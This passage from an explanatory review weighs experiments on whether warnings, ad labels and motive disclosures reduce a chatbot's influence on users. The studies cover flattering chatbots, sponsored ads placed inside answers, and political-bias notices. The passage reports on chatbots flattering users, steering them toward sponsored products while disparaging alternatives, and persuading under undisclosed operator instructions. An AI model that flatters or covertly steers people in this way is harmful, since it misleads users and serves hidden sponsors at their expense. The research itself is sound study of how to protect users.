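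However, the gap between trust and influence may be smaller than it looks. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The data do not rule this out for feeling in the right, where improvements of up to about 0.2 remain possible with either flattery warning.

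The flattery may also have had little influence for a warning to remove. In the separate experiment that compared flattering and neutral chatbots, a single conversation with the flattering one did not make people blame the other person more. Everyone in the warning experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so that experiment cannot show how much of the flattery's effect a warning removed.

Even if people had fully discounted the chatbot's flattery, these answers might not have changed much. Someone who learns that a salesperson earns a commission can move away from the product on offer. But a flattering chatbot pushes people toward what they already think, so a user who ignores its agreement returns to their original opinion. People who believed they were right before the chat could therefore still believe it afterward. To learn that they were wrong, they would need to hear the other person's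 side.

### What people prefer when ads carry a label

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched each of 258 chatbot conversations with a relevant ad and placed the ad in four positions. In one example, a user asked about the advantages of the Booking app, and the ad suggested Expedia. Twelve students and researchers compared two versions of an answer at a time. In half of the comparisons both ads were marked "Sponsored", and in the other half neither was.

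The table shows how much people liked each ad position overall. The four scores in a column add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if nobody cared where the ad went. The score for the early position can be calculated by subtracting the other three from 1.

| Position of the ad | Unmarked | Marked as sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
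| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred unmarked ads late in the answer but marked ads after the answer. In the statistical model, the ratio of two positions' scores gives the odds that people prefer one position to the other. Ignoring ties, people would prefer an unmarked ad late in the answer to one after the answer in 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.281), or 56%, of comparisons. If the ad were marked, they would prefer it after the answer 59% of the time.

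Annotators also chose which ad they would rather click if they had to click one. They favoured the ad after the answer, whether or not it was marked. A company that marks its ads can therefore put them where readers both like them best and are most willing to click. For unmarked ads, the position readers like best is not the one where they are most willing to click.

These preferences are about page layout and do not show whether people resist the ads. The annotators knew that every answer contained an ad, and for an attention check they had to say which version showed it earlier. They never compared a marked ad with an unmarked one, and nobody chose a product. Ai and colleagues therefore cannot say whether a mark makes people less likely to buy, or whether ordinary users would notice it.

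### Why some notices work better than others

The motive disclosure halved a chatbot's influence. The bookshop's warning and labels lowered sponsored choices, but by an amount that could be due to chance, and telling investors about the bank's bonus had no visible effect on their choice of fund. The results for the flattery warnings are compatible with a small benefit or none.

One possible reason is that people need to know which way the advice leans. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this most directly. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In a three-round conversation, GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of that belief without using false claims.

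Before the conversation, some people read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Others read that the chatbot's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. A third version of the notice added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from that party. A control group read nothing.

In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the notice about training data and by 0.86 with the one that also mentioned Altman, making the conversation 23% and 28% less persuasive, respectively. Both notices reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning about bias did. People who saw the strongest notice wrote and argued more, much like those who saw the motive disclosure in Britain.

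This is good evidence that a specific warning works better than a vague one, but the specific notices also linked the chatbot to a party that participants opposed, and people may resist a political rival more than they would a hotel chain. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the effect was larger among strong partisans or people who especially distrusted the other party, though detecting such differences requires a large sample.

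Whether people knew the direction of the chatbot's bias cannot fully explain the results. The bookshop's labels showed exactly which books the chatbot favoured, and the flattery warning described a bias toward the user's own view. In the British experiment, people could tell from the chatbot's arguments which side it was on, with or without the card.

The card may have worked better because it exposed how the chatbot would try to persuade people. The bookshop's labels marked the sponsored books but did not reveal that the chatbot was disparaging the others. In the travel-planning experiment, warnings at the moment of manipulation also made people less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations. But the flattery warning had little or no effect even though it described a tactic fairly well, so exposing a tactic may help only when people can do something about it.

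How people can respond to a notice depends partly on what else they know, and they usually know more about a policy than about an unfamiliar novel or the other side of a quarrel. This could explain why notices had more effect in the political experiments. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that their notices worked better for people who said they knew more about the topic. In the index-fund experiment, disclosing the bonus did not help investors, even though they could have compared the fees themselves. People may need other evidence to benefit from a notice or disclosure, but having it does not seem to be enough.

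Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning's effect depends on how the chatbot influences people. A warning encourages critical thinking, which helps against an argument. Flattery may instead work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners reduced those feelings. But flattering chatbots do not work through feelings alone. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, one-sided facts changed opinions more than validation did. As further explanations, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may think a general warning applies only to others, or may relax because they feel the warning has taught them how the system works.

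Most of these comparisons are between experiments that differ in many ways. The British study was about policies, while the flattery study was about people's own behaviour. The motive disclosure filled a page that people had to stay on for ten seconds, while the flattery warning was only a banner. The disclosure stated firmly that the chatbot had instructions to persuade, but the warning stated only that the chatbot "may" agree too readily. Hedged wording is unlikely to be decisive by itself, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's notices also used words such as "may" and "might".

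The results are also closer than "halved" and "no effect" suggest. The motive disclosure reduced the change in opinion by about 0.25 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.34. The plausible range for the flattery and harm warning's effect on how much people felt they were in the right runs from a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations to an increase of 0.02, so the two ranges overlap slightly. The motive disclosure probably did more, but showing why would require a larger experiment that tests both kinds of notice on the same topic.

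### Repeated notices and operators who adapt

Motive disclosures may become less effective with repetition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people could get used to them, and their participants saw only one. Even after ten seconds with the card, only 79% correctly recalled the motive disclosure at the end of the survey.

The disclosure raised recall by 77.7 percentage points compared with the identity disclosure. If it worked only on people who recalled it, it reduced the shift among them by about 8.6 points, which gives an average reduction of 6.7 points (0.777 × 8.6). If regular users clicked past the card so quickly that only 30% took it in, the same calculation would give 2.6 points. The true figure could be higher, since people might respond to a notice and later forget it, or might remember the chatbot's purpose from earlier visits.

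A real operator's chatbot could also push harder to make up for a disclosure, as human advisors did. The chatbot in the British experiment could not, because it had no information about which notice people had seen. But people in a real campaign could read the notice and close the window, which the experiment discouraged by requiring at least two rounds of conversation. The experiment may therefore overstate or understate how much protection a disclosure would give.

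### Dishonest and misleading notices

A motive disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to admit. Even honest campaigns have a reason to avoid disclosure, because people who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the disclosed instructions with those the chatbot receives.

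Poor enforcement could make users worse off if they take a missing notice as a sign of neutrality. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that sponsors pay one assistant in five, and that only a quarter of the paid ones disclose it. Out of 100 assistants, 95 show no notice, and 15 of those 95 (16%) are paid. If paid and unpaid assistants behave like the advisers in that example, a recommendation from an assistant without a notice is right 79% of the time, but a user who fully trusts the notices will believe it is right 90% of the time.

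A notice can also mislead without containing anything false. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people closer to the Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. People closer to the Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party. These statements were all true, and they made each group more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against its own party. A company that wanted to discredit a rival's assistant could select facts in the same way.

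### When the advice is good

The chatbot in that experiment was correcting people's mistakes, so the notices made good advice less effective. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of the control group gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest notice. That notice also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general.

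The Debrief describes research in which simple AI labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. People who respond this way become worse at telling true from false, whether or not their average trust changes.

A smaller shift in opinion therefore does not by itself show that a notice has helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure may have protected people from weak arguments, but it may equally have led them to dismiss sound ones. To find out, researchers would need to test the same notice with both good and bad advice and see whether it helps people tell them apart. The index-fund experiment included both, but its vague notice barely changed what investors chose in either case.
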